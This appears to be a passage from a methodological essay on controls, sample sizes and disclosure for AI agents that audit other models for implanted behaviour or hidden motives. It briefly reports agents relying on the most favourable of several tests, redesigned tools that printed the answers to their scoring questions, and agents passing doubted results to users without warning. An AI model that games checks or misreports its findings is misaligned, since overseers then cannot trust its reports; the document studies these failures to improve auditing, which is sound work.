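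*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* describes a similar control that uses placebo data instead of a placebo tool. For each of 11 datasets, an agent running on GPT-5.2-Codex answered a yes-or-no question 100 times from the real data and 100 times from a version with every column shuffled, which destroys any relationships between them. The researchers then measured the overlap between the two sets of answers, which is 1 minus the distance defined above, except that the answers lie on a continuous scale from a firm no to a firm yes.

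For five datasets, the agent's average answer was yes and clearly differed from its answers on shuffled data. For another, about schools in California, the average was also yes, but the overlap between the answers on real and shuffled data was 0.28, above the researchers' limit of 0.20. The agent sometimes found strong relationships even in shuffled data, because it misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable result.

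Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested written instructions against a placebo. Nine model configurations attempted 56 data-analysis tasks. They passed 67.5% with relevant instructions, 66.9% with equally long instructions about setting up office supplies, and 68.3% with no instructions, so the relevant instructions did not measurably help. But each model answered in a single step, so this is weak evidence about agents that investigate over many steps.

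No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given a plausible placebo tool to an agent investigating another model. The noise-mixing test by Haklay and colleagues comes closest, although its fully shuffled readings may have looked too strange to believe.

Output from the wrong target is easier to produce, because researchers can present one model's readings as another's. This control also appears to be untested on investigator agents, but similar ones have been used elsewhere. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) had agents answer questions using a source that contained either the right answer or a wrong one of the same type and similar length. Agents succeeded 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points more often with the right answer, so they were responding to the content and not just to having an extra source. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 11.1%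 of tasks without written skills, 12.5% with skills made for a different context, and 16.5% with the matching ones. About a quarter of the improvement with matching skills therefore didn't depend on having the right ones.

The fourth control is to have the agent write down its hypotheses, with probabilities, before its first tool call. If its final conclusions mostly repeat this list even when the readings favour something else, they probably come from its prior beliefs. Writing the list could make the agent more attached to those ideas, so researchers should get the list from separate copies of the agent or require it in only half of the runs.

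No study of investigator agents appears to have done this either. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) comes closest. It compares agents' answers without tools to their answers after receiving corrupted tool output. Agents frequently adopted the false content, even when they had answered correctly without tools. This counts against a strong version of the third view, at least for web searches, running code and delegating work to other models.

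### How many runs it takes

Suppose an agent finds the implanted behaviour in 60% of runs with one menu and 40% with another. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent runs they need for each menu is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

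where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. With $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.4$, this gives about 97. Telling 55% from 45% takes about 390. With only 16 runs per menu, as AuditBench has for each target, researchers would detect the difference between 60% and 40% about one time in five.

Many experiments are too small to detect the effects they're looking for. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reports a 180-run study of an agent solving hacking puzzles, in which the success rate was 8.9 percentage points higher with written skills. The 95% confidence interval ran from -6.8 to +24.6 points, so the skills could have lowered the success rate or raised it a lot.

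The 97 runs answer a question about one target. Repeating them on that target won't reveal whether the tool helps on others. Suppose a tool's true effect varies between targets with a standard deviation of 20 points, and success rates are around 50%. If researchers make $R$ runs per menu on each of $T$ targets, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20^2}{T} + \frac{0.5}{TR}}$$

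With 100 runs per menu on a single target, this is 21 points. Spreading the same 100 runs over 20 targets reduces it to about 8 points. The targets should also differ in training method, since *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that what interpretability tools reveal depends strongly on it.

Measuring how consistent an agent is requires running it several times, not just grading one run several times. Zhang notes that one well-known tool benchmark ran each model once and graded the output three times, which measures only the grader's consistency.

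### Checking with a second kind of tool

The oldest remedy in science for this bias is to check a finding with a different kind of tool. For example, agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* had to choose SAE features using a tool that reported only which texts activated each one. The best agent scored 92.91 for choosing features that separate relevant texts from others, close to the 98.92 for the experts' features. But when the evaluators used the chosen features to steer the model, the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features scored 57.75.

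The agents did well on the property their tool measured and much worse on one it didn't, as we would expect if their tools limited them. However, the comparison may favour the experts, because some of the experts' features came from a public collection chosen for steering. The agents also often misread the measurements they had, and could also have misread those from a steering tool.

In the experiments with corrupted tools, agents adopted fewer false results when prompts told them to verify what they received, and they lost little accuracy when the results were correct. Extra training and activation steering gave smaller or less consistent improvements. Without these prompts, agents sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning.

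Requiring a second tool to confirm each finding can introduce a new bias, because it excludes findings that only one tool can detect. An agent that must confirm every NLA reading with an SAE might have to discard the hidden motive behind the chocolate recipes, since the SAE trained without the planted documents had no feature for it.

### Letting agents make their own tools

An agent that can write its own tools isn't limited to the ones its builders chose, and HARP shows that building concepts during an investigation can work. The evidence on agents writing their own instructions is less encouraging. In Huang's experiment, a model wrote the instructions that didn't help, and *SkillsBench* (2026) reports that model-written skills don't reproduce the gains from human-curated ones. This is only indirect evidence about analysis tools, because instructions are not measuring instruments.

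A tool that an agent builds for itself is also likely to reflect the agent's prior beliefs. An agent that suspects sycophancy will probably write a program that measures sycophancy, and the results will look like independent evidence. Having another agent write the test without knowing the favoured hypothesis would reduce this problem.

### Redesigning tools for agents

People designed most analysis tools for human readers. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents redesign statistical models to be easier for language models to understand. An agent repeatedly rewrote a program that fits a model to data and prints a description of the fitted model. The researchers scored each version on how well it predicted outcomes in 65 datasets, and on whether a language model could answer questions about the fitted model from the description alone.

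They then gave ten of the resulting tools to four data-analysis agents and tested the agents on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets with research questions and expert analyses. GPT-4o compared the agents' work with the experts' and scored the agents' work for correctness, completeness and clarity.

| Agent | Gain in average score from the new tools |
|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% |
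| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 7.9% |

Singh and colleagues also checked whether drawing attention to any software package would have the same effect. They used the same prompt but pointed the agents to one of two existing packages. This changed the scores of the two Copilot agents by no more than 3.4%, so it can't explain their large gains. Codex's score rose by almost 3%, more than a third of its improvement from the new tools.

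This is the best evidence that redesigning tools can help agents, but it concerns tables of data, not the insides of AI models. Barez and colleagues consider it an open problem to build interpretability tools that give agents exceptional gains.

The new tools could also be biased. Some versions printed the answers to the questions used to score them, and did much worse on new questions. One of the better tools describes a curved relationship to the agent as a single slope, but uses the curve to make predictions. An agent that reads only the description could easily conclude that the effect is the same everywhere.

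That tool also prints a slope for every variable, which makes it easy to report a small effect. On a dataset about contests between groups of capuchin monkeys, this let agents give the direction of particular effects, and completeness scores rose by 2.7 points out of 10 for both Codex and Claude. The directions may be right, since the judge compared them with an expert analysis. But *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* found an overlap of 0.54 between an agent's answers to the real and shuffled versions of the same dataset. Running the shuffled-data test with the new tools would show whether agents report directions even when there is no effect to find.

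### What an automated report should disclose

Readers can't correct for the influence of an agent's tools if they don't know which tools it had. "The target is sycophantic" is much less informative than this invented alternative: "Eleven of 16 runs reported sycophancy. The agent read 50 transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour, never used text completion, and had no access to the training data."

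An automated report should list every tool the agent could have used, including the ones it ignored. It should give the tools' descriptions and the order they appeared in, since both affect which tools agents choose, as well as the settings and filters that determined what the agent saw. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando do much of this by printing their agent's instructions in full, including the default layer and the number of prompts.

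The report should say what each tool can't show and how often it is wrong, if anyone has measured this. A tool's own confidence is a poor substitute for a measured error rate. In an example from *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle gave 100% confidence to both a correct answer and an incorrect one. When sampled twenty times, it repeated the correct answer 75% of the time and the incorrect one 10% of the time.

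Readers also need to know which hypotheses the agent dropped and how many tests it ran. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, lists this reporting among the steps that current systems most often omit, along with calculating the necessary number of runs and registering the main comparison in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template for human researchers to report similar information about their pilot tests, including how many prompt versions and which models they tried. Without this information, readers couldn't tell if someone had tried six menus and reported only the one with the clearest result.
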